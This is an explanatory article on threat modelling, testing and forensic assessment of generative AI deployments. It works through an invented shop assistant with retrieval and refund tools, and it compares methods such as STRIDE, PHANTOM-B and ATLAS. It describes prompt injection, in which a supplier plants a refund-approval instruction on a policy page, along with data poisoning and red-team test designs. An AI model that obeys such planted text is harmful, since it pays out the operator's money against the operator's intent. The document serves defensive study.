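# Threat modelling and forensic risk assessment of generative AI deployments: methods and limits

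## What is assessed, and what an assessment can claim

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other content in response to an input. Companies that offer one to the public usually add instructions, documents, software tools, filters and records. A deployment consists of the model, these additions and the people who use it. Chatbots, applications built on someone else's model and agents that act on a user's behalf are all deployments. Risk assessors want to know how a deployment could cause harm, how likely that is and how bad it would be. They study its design, attack it in tests, watch it in use and examine the records that remain after something has gone wrong.

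### The parts of a deployment

OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide maintained by software-security practitioners, warns that "the model is not the system", so a conclusion about a model's security does not automatically hold for the application, documents and tools around it.

An invented example, figures included, makes the parts easier to see. A shop sells household goods online and runs a support assistant on its website. The shop did not build the assistant's model, which another company, the provider, runs. The shop's software sends requests to the model through an API, an interface between programs, at an address called the provider's endpoint. The shop has written a system prompt, the standing instructions that its software places before every customer's text. It keeps a retrieval store of policy pages on returns, delivery and guarantees, which its suppliers can edit. The assistant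 has an order-lookup tool and a refund tool that pays up to £100 at a time. An output filter checks each reply. The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day, and the shop keeps its logs for 30 days.

Suppose a customer writes that a £35 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

1. The website passes the message to the shop's application, which searches the retrieval store and finds two relevant passages on the returns page.
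2. The application assembles one long input from the system prompt, the two passages, a description of the tools and the customer's message, and sends it to the endpoint.
3. The model returns text, in this case a request in a fixed format to look up the order. The model cannot open the order database itself. The application reads the request, runs the lookup and sends the model a second input that includes the result.
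4. The model returns a request for a £35 refund. The application compares the amount with the cap and pays.
5. The model produces a reply for the customer, the output filter checks it, and the website displays it.

The application writes to the log along the way. The customer sees only the first message and the last reply, but the model also receives retrieved passages, which a supplier may have written. OWASP calls retrieval "a second, mostly invisible input channel". Everything in that channel reaches the model as text, and the model has no dependable way to distinguish information from instructions. A supplier could add a sentence to the returns page telling the assistant to approve every refund. This is prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes it follow instructions its operator did not intend. The £100 cap would still hold because ordinary code enforces it outside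 the model, whereas a line in the system prompt forbidding large refunds might not.

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. The shop has one between its suppliers and its retrieval store, another between its application and the provider, and a third between the model's output and the refund tool. Responsibility divides along similar lines. According to OWASP, the provider of a hosted model operates the model and its servers, while the customer business is still responsible for its prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. If the shop ran a downloaded model on its own servers, it would also have to protect the model files and keep the servers patched.

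### A public chatbot and the same model behind an API

Many providers sell the same model as a public chatbot and through an API, and the chatbot is a deployment with its own added parts. Anthropic's Claude apps, for example, place a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and updates to this prompt do not apply to the API (*System prompts*, Anthropic documentation). Chat interfaces can also include moderation filters, and rules that adapt to the user's tone. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, such layers can greatly change the model's output.

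API calls and chatbots also differ in memory. An API call is usually stateless, so the model receives nothing from earlier conversations unless the caller sends it, whereas a chatbot may adapt to a returning user. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which identical prompts produced different responses in stateless calls than in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions.

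The shop's assistant differs from both the provider's public chatbot and the bare endpoint. A journalist who tries the public chatbot is testing a deployment with a different system prompt and no refund tool, while a researcher who sends bare prompts to the endpoint is testing the model without anything the shop added.

### Threat, vulnerability, harm and risk

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes between terms that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. It defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could damage an organisation or individuals through an information system, via unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. In the same glossary, a vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, and threat sources include accidents as well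 as deliberate attacks. Harm is the damage itself, and the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms AI incidents and potential dangers AI hazards. Both NIST and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) define risk as a combination of the size of a possible harm and its likelihood.

In the shop, a supplier who might plant an instruction is a threat. The vulnerability is that suppliers' edits enter the model's input. The harm would be money paid out on false claims, and the risk depends on how often that happens and how much each false payment costs. If one conversation in 20,000 ended in a false refund of £100, the shop would lose £100 a day, or £36,500 a year. The cap limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments.

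A threat with no path to harm may need no treatment. OWASP gives the example of an agent that is open to prompt injection but cannot send data to an outsider. If the owner's only worry is a leak of company secrets, the threat is theoretical. The shop cannot dismiss the threat on these grounds, because its assistant can look up orders and its replies go directly to whoever is typing.

NIST's definition of a threat comes from information security and fits generative models imperfectly. If the assistant gives a customer a returns period of 60 days when it is 30, it has produced a plausible falsehood without any security breach. OWASP restricts its own scope to manipulation by attackers and treats such errors as a separate source of unwanted behaviour. An assessor who kept to that scope would miss what is probably the assistant's most common failure. A threat model must therefore be a structured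 account of who or what could make the system fail, how, and what its operators do about it.

### Modelling, testing, forensics and risk assessment

Threat modelling starts from the design, so a team can do it before any code runs. *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, places it in the design phase, when the system is still easy to change. The team draws the flow of data and works out what could go wrong at each step, often with a checklist of threat types such as STRIDE. The result is a list of possible failures that nobody has yet shown to occur.

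Testing needs a running system. It includes ordinary quality checks and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. AWS uses its threat models to set the scope of its penetration tests, so a threat the modellers overlooked may also go untested. Test results also go out of date. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after release, as users change their habits or find unplanned uses.

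Much of the literature uses "AI forensics" for software that helps investigators sort through seized phones and disks, but the meaning that matters for deployments is the investigation of AI systems themselves. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish this work by three conditions: it follows an incident; its findings must withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute; and the investigator rarely controls the whole system. An engineer reading the shop's logs to fix a fault only needs to find it, but an investigator must also be able to show that nobody altered the logs, so preserving evidence is part of the job.

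"Audit" can refer to more than one of these categories. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat auditing as scrutiny before release, while Vadlamani and colleagues want audits to run throughout a system's life. When a company announces that its assistant has passed an audit, readers cannot tell from the word alone which kind of evidence supports the claim.

Risk assessment combines the results of the other work into a judgement. NIST expects those who manage risk to analyse threats and vulnerabilities and to take account of controls already planned or in place. At the shop, someone has to weigh the chance of a hostile supplier, the results of the refund tests and last month's complaints against the cap and the filter, and decide whether suppliers should keep editing the pages.

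### Who can examine what

The evidence available depends on who is looking. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access according to what the examiner can obtain.

| Access | What the examiner can reach | Usual holder | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internals: its weights (the numbers that training has set), training data and training configuration | The company that made the model | The provider |
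| Grey-box | Logs, system prompt, retrieval store, tool records and configuration, without the model's internals | A business that deploys another company's model | The shop |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside | Users, outside researchers, and investigators who arrive after the event | A customer or a journalist |

Real access does not always fit the table's levels. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's own example, a regulator starts with black-box access, whereas Vadlamani and colleagues list regulators under grey- or white-box access because they may review documents and logs. A higher level also does not always include everything available at a lower one. For example, the provider holds the weights of the shop's model, but only the shop can look up who edited the returns page last Tuesday.

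*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "grey-box" to mean partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word. By that definition, the shop would have only black-box access to the model, even with all its logs. The table's definition suits deployments better because many of the parts that can fail lie outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training data and a developer's internal test results.

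How much an auditor gains from more access to a model depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, their depth of access to a model and the number of queries they could make. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Deeper access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was large enough to use them. This difference makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs.

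Another task was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest answers from swapped ones. Auditors who saw only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made, and access to the model's internals raised the score. In a third experiment, on lies told by four large language models, access to the hidden layer nearest the output (the model's last stage of internal computation) added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. But the score of auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from their training. The first two experiments used small classifiers built for the purpose, so their exact figures are weak evidence about a shop's assistant. The contrast between the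 tasks is more useful, because it shows that an assessor has to settle what the assessment must establish before arguing about access.

### Four kinds of claim

An *existence claim* is a claim that a failure can happen, such as "The assistant can be induced to refund an order that the customer never returned." A single genuine transcript can establish it if the record shows that the transcript came from the shop's assistant and not from another deployment of the same model. Black-box access is often enough to establish this kind of claim.

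A *frequency claim* is about how often a failure happens, for example that the assistant misstates the returns period in one conversation in 500. Supporting it requires a count of failures, a count of conversations and a reason to think that the conversations examined resemble the rest. An attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed, does not meet the last condition because most customers are not attacking the assistant. A frequency claim also needs an agreed definition of failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups, under which a given score should mean the same thing for each group. Both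 sides could support their position with data because they were measuring different things. The shop would have a similar but smaller problem if its graders, the people or programs that judge each reply, disagreed over whether a goodwill refund on day 31 was an error.

An *absence claim* states that a failure does not happen, or happens no more often than a stated rate. Testing can support the weaker form, which states a rate, but no finite run of clean tests can prove the strong form, such as "The assistant never reveals one customer's address to another". OWASP says that evaluation "characterizes behaviour; it does not prove correctness". If the assistant leaked an address once in 10,000 conversations, the shop would have two leaks a day, but a test of 500 conversations would probably find none. Charnock and colleagues warn that limited access can also leave evaluators with false negatives,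 which are dangerous capabilities that exist but go undetected.

A *causal claim* states what produced an event, for example, that the £90 refund on 3 March went out because a supplier had added an instruction to the returns page. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how access limits such findings. In it, a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm, which has grey-box access, finds that a suspicious entry in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reports its finding with medium confidence. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the data used to adapt the model, and claims high confidence. The regulator can show the harmful behaviour only in a substitute model that imitates the original. It cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault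 in the input, so its confidence is low.

Those grades illustrate an argument and do not come from a study of real investigations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and they caution that even white-box techniques yield indicators that are often approximate and do not automatically prove cause. They also insist that investigators keep open the possibility that no attack occurred, since a model that works as designed can still produce a harmful output.

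The shop would have to weigh whether the supplier's edit, the customer's wording, a change to the model by its provider or plain error caused the refund of 3 March. If the customer's bank queries the payment in mid-April, the log that might have shown which passages the model received will already be gone.

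## Threat models built from the design

Before opening the assistant to customers, the shop could have foreseen the missing log by comparing how long it keeps its logs with how long a bank may take to query a payment. Threat modelling is a systematic way to make such comparisons while the system is still being designed.

Adam Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper on threats to language models, builds on his Four Question Framework for threat modelling, which asks:

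1. what system the team is building or changing;
2. how that system could fail or be attacked;
3. how the team will deal with those problems;
4. whether the team has done this work well enough.

Analysts answer the first question with a diagram, the second with a checklist and the third with a list of countermeasures. The fourth is a check on the work itself and has been the hardest to answer.

### Drawing the system

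The usual drawing of a design is a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the builder's control. Processes are running software, data stores hold information, and data flows are the arrows that connect the other three.

STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft more than 25 years ago, starts from a diagram of the system. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) divides the method into four steps. The analyst draws the diagram and writes down the security assumptions, then matches each element with the threat types that apply to that kind of element. For each match, the analyst works through a list of concrete threats, discards those that the assumptions rule out, and documents the rest.

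The shop's diagram has 25 elements. The table lists them with the threat types that the method assigns to each kind of element. A pair is one element combined with one threat type.

| Kind of element | At the shop | Threat types to consider | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity (3) | Customer, supplier, provider's endpoint | Spoofing, repudiation | 6 |
| Process (4) | Application, order-lookup tool, refund tool, output filter | All six | 24 |
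| Data store (4) | System prompt, retrieval store, order database, log | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 12 |
| Data flow (14) | Customer's message, supplier's edit, retrieved passages, system prompt text, input to the model, model's output, lookup request, order record, lookup result, refund request, payment, draft reply, final reply, log entries | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 42 |

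That makes 84 pairs for a fairly simple assistant, and each pair can represent several concrete threats. Analysts keep the work manageable by treating similar elements as one, which the method's documentation calls reduction.

The way analysts draw the system affects which threats they find with the checklist. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, a 2025 conference paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi planned to run a downloaded language model on their own servers, so they drew it as a process and considered all six threat types. They write that if they had called the model through an API, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats.

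The shop calls its model through an API, so under the same rule the model's own entry would omit tampering, the category in which Nagaraja and Bahsi place prompt injection. The threat would still apply to the data flows that lead to the model, but an analyst who thinks of tampering with a data flow as network interception may write "the connection is encrypted" and move on. The shop would do better to draw the model as a process, even though another company runs it.

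Trust boundaries raise a similar problem. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight. They treated components inside a boundary as trusted, generally did not analyse them directly, and treated every flow across a boundary as suspect. If the shop drew one boundary around everything it owns, the retrieval store would be inside it, along with the order database. The supplier's edit would still cross the boundary on its way in, but the passages would then move from the store to the application without further scrutiny. The important boundary is between text the shop wrote and text someone else could have written, and the store holds both.

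### From a supplier's page to a refund

With the drawing done, the analyst goes through the six threat types. At the shop they could look like this:

- Spoofing is impersonation: a thief signs in with a supplier's stolen password.
- Tampering is unauthorised change, such as a new sentence that the thief adds to the returns page.
- Repudiation is the denial of an action when no record can settle the matter. The supplier denies making the edit, and the log has expired.
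- Information disclosure would occur if a customer obtained another customer's address through the order-lookup tool.
- Denial of service makes a system unavailable. A script could send thousands of long messages until the assistant stops responding.
- Elevation of privilege gives someone powers they should not have: a person who may only edit text causes a payment.

The planted refund instruction involves at least three of these types, and a checklist organised by element splits it across several entries. An attack tree brings those entries together. The analyst writes an unwanted outcome at the top, lists the ways of reaching it underneath, and breaks each way into the conditions it needs. Some conditions are alternatives, and others must all hold at once.

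The shop pays a refund to which nobody is entitled if any one of these happens:

- A customer talks the assistant into it, with a false story or with instructions typed into the chat.
- A planted instruction triggers it, which requires all of the following:
  - someone can edit a supplier's page, either as a dishonest supplier or with a stolen password;
  - the application retrieves the edited passage during a conversation about a refund;
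  - the model follows the passage and requests a refund;
  - the application pays without checking the request against the order.
- The model misreads the returns policy and requests a refund, with no attacker involved.
- Someone with a stolen staff password calls the refund tool directly.

Strictly speaking, a model error that no attacker caused does not belong in an attack tree. Including it does no harm, though, and shows that the first three branches all pass through the point where the application receives a refund request and decides whether to pay. The shop cannot easily remove the earlier conditions for the planted instruction, because suppliers need to edit their pages, the application will retrieve the returns page, and Shostack considers prompt injection "currently unsolvable". The shop can address the last condition with ordinary code that confirms that the order exists, belongs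 to this customer, has arrived and has not already been refunded, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid.

That check would not catch a customer who lies about a cracked kettle, but a human clerk would have the same trouble. If a customer makes a second claim within a month, the shop could send it to a member of staff. These measures do not address the fourth branch, which needs better protection of staff accounts.

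The tree also reveals an assumption about motive. Refunds go back to the card that paid for the order, so a dishonest supplier gains money only with an accomplice who has bought something. If a later version of the refund tool let customers name a different account, the accomplice would no longer need to use their own card, and the attack would become more attractive. Stating in the threat model that refunds return to the original card would alert whoever proposes that change.

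*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) summarises two earlier experiments comparing attack trees with misuse cases, which are written accounts of how someone could abuse a feature. Participants found more threats with attack trees in both experiments, but the difference was not statistically significant in the one run in an industrial setting.

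The shop's finished threat model would include a table like this one. For each entry, the last column gives a test to try on a copy of the system.

| Threat | Countermeasure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's page tells the assistant to approve refunds | Staff review edits before publication; the application checks every refund against the order | Plant an instruction in a copy of the store, hold ordinary refund conversations, and count refund requests and payments separately |
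| A customer argues or instructs the assistant into a refund | The same order check; staff handle repeat claims | Run scripted false claims and typed instructions from test accounts |
| A customer sees someone else's order | The lookup tool returns only the signed-in customer's orders | Sign in as one test customer and request another's order by number |
| The assistant misstates the returns period | Replies about returns link to the current policy; staff review a sample | Put questions with known answers to the assistant in many wordings |
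| A supplier denies an edit | The store keeps a history of edits under named accounts for longer than 30 days | Make an edit and try to trace it after the ordinary log has expired |
| Long or repeated messages exhaust the service | Limits on message length and on requests per customer | Exceed both limits and confirm that other customers still get replies |

The first test counts refund requests and payments separately because they measure different parts of the system. If the model requests a refund in 30 of 100 conversations and the application pays none, the model is easy to fool but the check works. If the model requests none, the test doesn't show whether the check works.

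### What STRIDE misses in a language model

The misstated returns period is in the table because somebody at the shop thought of it. None of the six STRIDE threat types would have suggested it, since nobody impersonates, intrudes or tampers. STRIDE also has no category for staff who stop checking the assistant's work because it is usually right. Prompt injection fits under tampering or elevation of privilege, but only if the analyst already knows that a returns page can act as an instruction. A data flow diagram doesn't show this, because the arrow from the retrieval store looks the same as any other data flow.

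Shostack's answer is to keep STRIDE for the system as a whole and to add PHANTOM-B for the parts that involve a language model. The name is an acronym for eight threats, written for teams that use a model and not for those that train one. Applied to the shop, they come out as follows:

- Prompt injection covers both the customer's typed instructions and the planted sentence on the returns page.
- Hallucination is an output at odds with facts, mathematics or common sense, such as the 60-day returns period.
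- Anthropomorphisation means treating the model as a person. A developer who writes "never approve large refunds" in the system prompt and expects obedience is relying on a human reaction. Shostack even wonders whether naming the forbidden act could make it more likely.
- Non-explainability becomes a problem when the assistant refuses a refund and the customer demands a reason. Shostack warns that a model asked to explain itself will produce something plausible, which need not be an accurate account of what happened.
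- Training issues include bad or deliberately poisoned training data. The shop cannot change what the provider used, but it can take the matter into account when it chooses a model.
- Over-reliance is accepting the model's output because checking costs time and money. A refund tool that pays whatever the model requests would be an example.
- Missing security engineering is a catch-all for ordinary software precautions that a team skipped in its hurry to ship.
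- Biases could show up if the assistant were readier to believe customers who write fluent English.

Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI extends STRIDE by adding the data and models of the machine-learning process to what an analyst must examine.

Other additions are catalogues, organised differently. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which sorts attack techniques by what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage, from reconnaissance to the removal of data. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, counted 14 such goals and 58 techniques, six of them specific to language models. They list prompt injection under four goals: gaining initial access, keeping it, evading defences and obtaining greater privileges. ATLAS is therefore useful for following an attack through its stages, but less useful for the returns period, where there is no attacker.

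OWASP's top ten risks for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first. The list also includes excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe, and improper output handling, in which other software uses the model's output without checking it. The unchecked refund request falls under both. Another OWASP top ten covers agentic applications, which plan and act through tools, and includes goal hijacking and tool misuse. The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO is also meant for agents. It divides a system into layers, from the underlying model up to the environment where agents interact, and the analyst looks for threats within and between layers.

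The catalogues match only partly. Nagaraja and Bahsi found no equivalent in the 2024 version of ATLAS for OWASP's entries on insecure output handling, excessive agency and overreliance. Jedrzejewski and colleagues, working with similar versions, matched insecure output handling to the ATLAS technique of extracting a model's system prompt. OWASP's numbering has also changed. LLM06 stood for the disclosure of sensitive information in the version Nagaraja and Bahsi used, but it now stands for excessive agency. If a threat model records only the code, a reader who looks it up in another edition may find a different threat.

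### A short list or a full catalogue

Shostack stops at eight threats partly because people can remember a short list and use it in a design meeting without much training. New problems with language models appear all the time, and he compares the eight threats to genres of music because they help people place a problem they haven't seen before. He also means them to prompt thinking, and warns that a specific threat may not fit neatly under any one of them. He leaves out countermeasures because other guides cover them and they change faster than the threats.

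His other reason is impatience with the alternatives. In *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he complains that most guidance on AI risk is vague about which situation it addresses, or lists advice without setting priorities. He adds that some of it asks readers to do the impossible, such as estimate how likely an attacker is to do something, when they may know no more about that than the people who wrote the guidance.

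Catalogues are useful mainly because they show newcomers attacks they may not know about. The question "How could someone prompt inject?" helps a person who has seen it done, but a developer at the shop who has never heard of instructions hidden in documents may think only of customers typing into the chat window. Catalogues also give testers specific techniques to try, and two teams that use the same entry can compare results.

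Neither side has much evidence. A table in the *PHANTOM-B* paper compares the tool with its rivals, rating it low in effort and detail and ATLAS high in both, but the ratings are Shostack's own and the paper reports no trial. He marks most of MAESTRO's row "not evaluated", but rates the effort of learning it as very high and notes that it does not follow his four questions. Studies of actual threat modelling suggest that a catalogue helps less than one would expect. The students whom Scandariato and colleagues observed had a detailed catalogue and still missed most of what was in it.

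### How much analysts find

Scandariato and colleagues followed 57 final-year master's students in computer science over three editions of a course. Their main results come from the first two editions, in which 41 students in ten teams analysed a publishing system for digital newspapers. The students had lectures on STRIDE, about 50 pages of documentation and a published catalogue of threat trees, which break general threats down into specific ones. Each team could choose which part of the system to analyse. Two of the researchers then independently judged all 260 reported threats. They disagreed on fewer than 4% and settled those by discussion.

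They measured two things. Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that the team found:

precision = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

recall = correct ÷ (correct + overlooked)

The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. Averaged across teams, precision was about 81% and recall about 36%. A threat on a team's list was therefore probably real, but a threat's absence from the list was little evidence that the system was free of it.

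Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and overlooked only two, but also reported 15 incorrect ones. Its diagram was the smallest, with seven elements. Another team found eight threats and overlooked 52. Without the most successful team, average recall drops to about 29%.

The work was slow. Each team spent about 25 person-hours and identified 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. Teams that spent more hours did not find more correct threats, so giving an analyst another week may not help.

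The researchers counted a threat as overlooked if it appeared in the catalogue, applied to the system and was missing from the report. They counted a reported threat as correct only if it matched something in the catalogue, so they would have counted a real danger that the catalogue lacked as a mistake. This may have made little difference for newspaper software of that period. But many threats to language models are newer than the catalogue, so an analyst could score highly by this method while knowing nothing about prompt injection.

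Later work on STRIDE gives some support to these figures. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) notes that the 2015 study reported similar values for one version of the method, but under conditions too different for a direct comparison. Mbaka and Tuma add that a comparison found no significant difference in productivity or precision between applying STRIDE to single elements and applying it to the interactions between them.

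The order of work may matter more than the variant. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared, in an industrial case study, a technique that considers risk at the start of the analysis with one that leaves it to the end. The participants who began with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether the attacks were feasible. The others finished early and found more medium- and low-priority threats. The researchers saw no difference in productivity. This is a reason for the shop to begin with the refund tool, which can lose money, and leave the remaining pairs for later.

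### Telling real threats from bogus ones

Once threats have been listed, someone has to decide which ones deserve attention. Mbaka and Tuma tested this step on 41 master's students in a pilot for a larger experiment, which they described in a registered report, a plan that researchers publish before they collect their main data. Each student received two scenarios. One was an update to a code repository on GitHub, and the other was the deployment of software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. For each scenario, the students had to pick out the real threats from a list of five real and five bogus ones. Some had a data flow diagram, some could ask ChatGPT (the 3.5 Turbo model), some had both and some had neither.

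| Help available | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT only | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The students who could ask ChatGPT accepted more of the real threats and more of the bogus ones. In the group with both kinds of help, the two numbers were so close that the students were hardly telling real threats from bogus ones. Those with no help accepted the fewest bogus threats and still recognised about three-quarters of the real ones. According to Mbaka and Tuma, everyone in the ChatGPT groups took the first answer the model gave, and only two of those 21 students had any hands-on experience of security.

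Each group had about ten people, so none of these differences is reliable. The model is also several generations old, and a current one might recognise more of the bogus threats. How the students used it could matter with any model, since someone who accepts the first answer won't catch its errors. Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the experiment with practitioners. The diagram made no significant difference to how many bogus threats the students accepted. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a related 2025 study by Mbaka and other colleagues as concluding that written descriptions of the system and its threats are sometimes more useful than diagrams for checking an analysis.

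Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' own study is closer to the shop's situation. They worked with a small company whose software uses language models hosted by Microsoft to read customers' emails and attachments and write market reports. From 337 search results, they selected three methods designed for such systems. The first is based on STRIDE. The second, ADMIn, starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that draws on ATLAS and OWASP's material. They applied all three to the company's four processes that use generative AI and compared the results with OWASP's list of ten.

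One entry on the list, weaknesses in how documents are indexed for retrieval, did not apply to the company's system. Of the other nine, the STRIDE-based method covered three: disclosure of sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and unbounded consumption of computing resources. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered those three and prompt injection. No method covered supply chains, improper output handling, excessive agency, leaks of the system prompt or misinformation.

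The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, which is how the supplier's sentence takes effect, even though the method had been adapted to AI. All three methods missed excessive agency and improper output handling, which are why a successful injection could cost the shop money. An analyst who relied on any one of them could have produced a threat model that looked sound but lacked the branch of the attack tree that ends in a payment.

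However, the study covers only one system, and the researchers had to judge which OWASP category each threat belonged to. They were conservative and left a category empty if the match was unclear. OWASP's list is also an imperfect standard for comparison, since it is itself a selection of threats.

Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They rated ThreatFinderAI best in every respect, including the effort they expected it to take. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said that the team would not have spotted data leaks through cloud services on its own. This supports the case for catalogues, at least for teams without a security specialist. But the developers had only read about the methods, so their answers cannot show whether they would still be using one after six months. They also said that they would need templates,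 a short training session and a link to their task-tracking system.

### Threat models written by language models

If threat modelling takes 33 minutes per correct threat, using a language model for it is an obvious idea. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose ThreMoLIA, a tool that would do this for applications that themselves contain language models. It would retrieve design documents, diagrams and older threat models, pass them to a language model with the user's request, and check the result. It could also update the threat model whenever the design changes, which people seldom find time to do.

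The proposal is a plan that includes a first trial, in which the researchers described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and asked for a threat model. The model referred to ATLAS and the OWASP list and offered a choice between them. The researchers found this encouraging, but it is not evidence that the model would find the right threats. They acknowledge the more basic problem that there is no agreed benchmark for the quality of a threat model, and their first task is to create one.

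AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, tested a smaller part of threat modelling by giving five language models the names of six known threats to 5G networks and asking them to choose the STRIDE types that applied to each. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Perplexity's Sonar, all since superseded. Average accuracy was 63% when the models received only the instructions, and 71% when they also had worked examples and could search the internet. The best model's accuracy across all conditions was 72%.

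Those percentages overstate how well the models did. Six threats and six types make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and only 14 of them are "yes" in the researchers' answer key, so answering "no" every time would score 61%. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and doesn't count correct "no" answers, was 52% for the models that had only the instructions and about ten points higher with examples and internet search.

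Some of the mistakes are debatable. All five models classed the impersonation of a network component as spoofing, while the answer key listed only information disclosure because it was written from the point of view of the user whose data would leak. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy accept that their classification may not be the only correct one. The models' tendency to stop at the first consequence is more telling. They classed eavesdropping as information disclosure but almost always left out the spoofing and tampering it could lead to.

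At the shop, a model with the same habit might list "supplier edits the returns page" as tampering without considering the refund. But the experiment did not show the models a system design or ask them to discover threats, so it provides little evidence of how well they would produce a whole threat model. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy also cite a more favourable study by Sędkowski, who gave three models the results of network scans and concluded that they detected threats about as well as people do.

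### What a finished threat model supports

A path in a threat model is a hypothesis. In *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied STRIDE to GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share, and identified 26 potential ways to attack them. They confirmed 19, partly or fully, in real-world settings, but did not confirm the other seven. Until someone has run the test in the first row of the shop's table, the shop can claim only that a planted instruction might produce a refund.

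The tree contains no information about how often this would happen, because the design doesn't show what share of planted instructions the model would follow or how many suppliers are dishonest. Teams often score threats with schemes such as DREAD or CVSS, but a score based only on the design is an opinion about frequency rather than a measurement.

The shop also cannot claim that its list is complete. Mbaka and Tuma point out that threat analysis has no "definition of done", meaning no test for when a team may stop. The recall figures show how much trained people can miss even when they have a catalogue containing the answers. An auditor who reads in the shop's file that "threat modelling identified no further risks" can tell that the team stopped looking, but not whether other risks remain.

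The assumptions are more reliable than the list because anyone can check them, for example by looking in the code to see whether refunds return to the original card. In a study by Scandariato and colleagues, one team assumed unlimited storage, which removed some denial-of-service threats from its analysis. Another assumed that storage was shared with other systems, which added threats of disclosure. Both teams wrote their assumption down, so a reader could see which conclusions depended on it. If the shop raises the refund cap from £100 to £500, its developers can use the same kind of record to see which branches of the tree to work through again.

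## Attack tests on running systems

The first test in the shop's threat model is to plant an instruction in a copy of the retrieval store and count the refunds. Two testers could report very different numbers, because the threat model doesn't specify how many wordings they try, whether they may read the assistant's replies and try again, or who decides that a refund was wrong. The shop should settle these points in writing before the test, because a team that settles them afterwards can choose whichever version gives the better result.

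### Specifying the test

The shop's specification could look like this:

| Part of the specification | At the shop |
|---|---|
| Target and configuration | A copy of the assistant with a named version of the model, the current system prompt, the output filter and the order check; payments go to a dummy account |
| Attacker's access | Can edit one supplier's page and chat with the assistant as a customer; cannot see the system prompt |
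| Attack set | Ten planted instructions, each tried in 20 scripted conversations in which no refund is due |
| Budget | Up to five rewrites of each instruction after the tester has read the replies |
| Success | The application pays a refund that the order record does not justify; the testers count refund requests separately |
| Grader | A script that compares payments with orders; a member of staff decides unclear cases |

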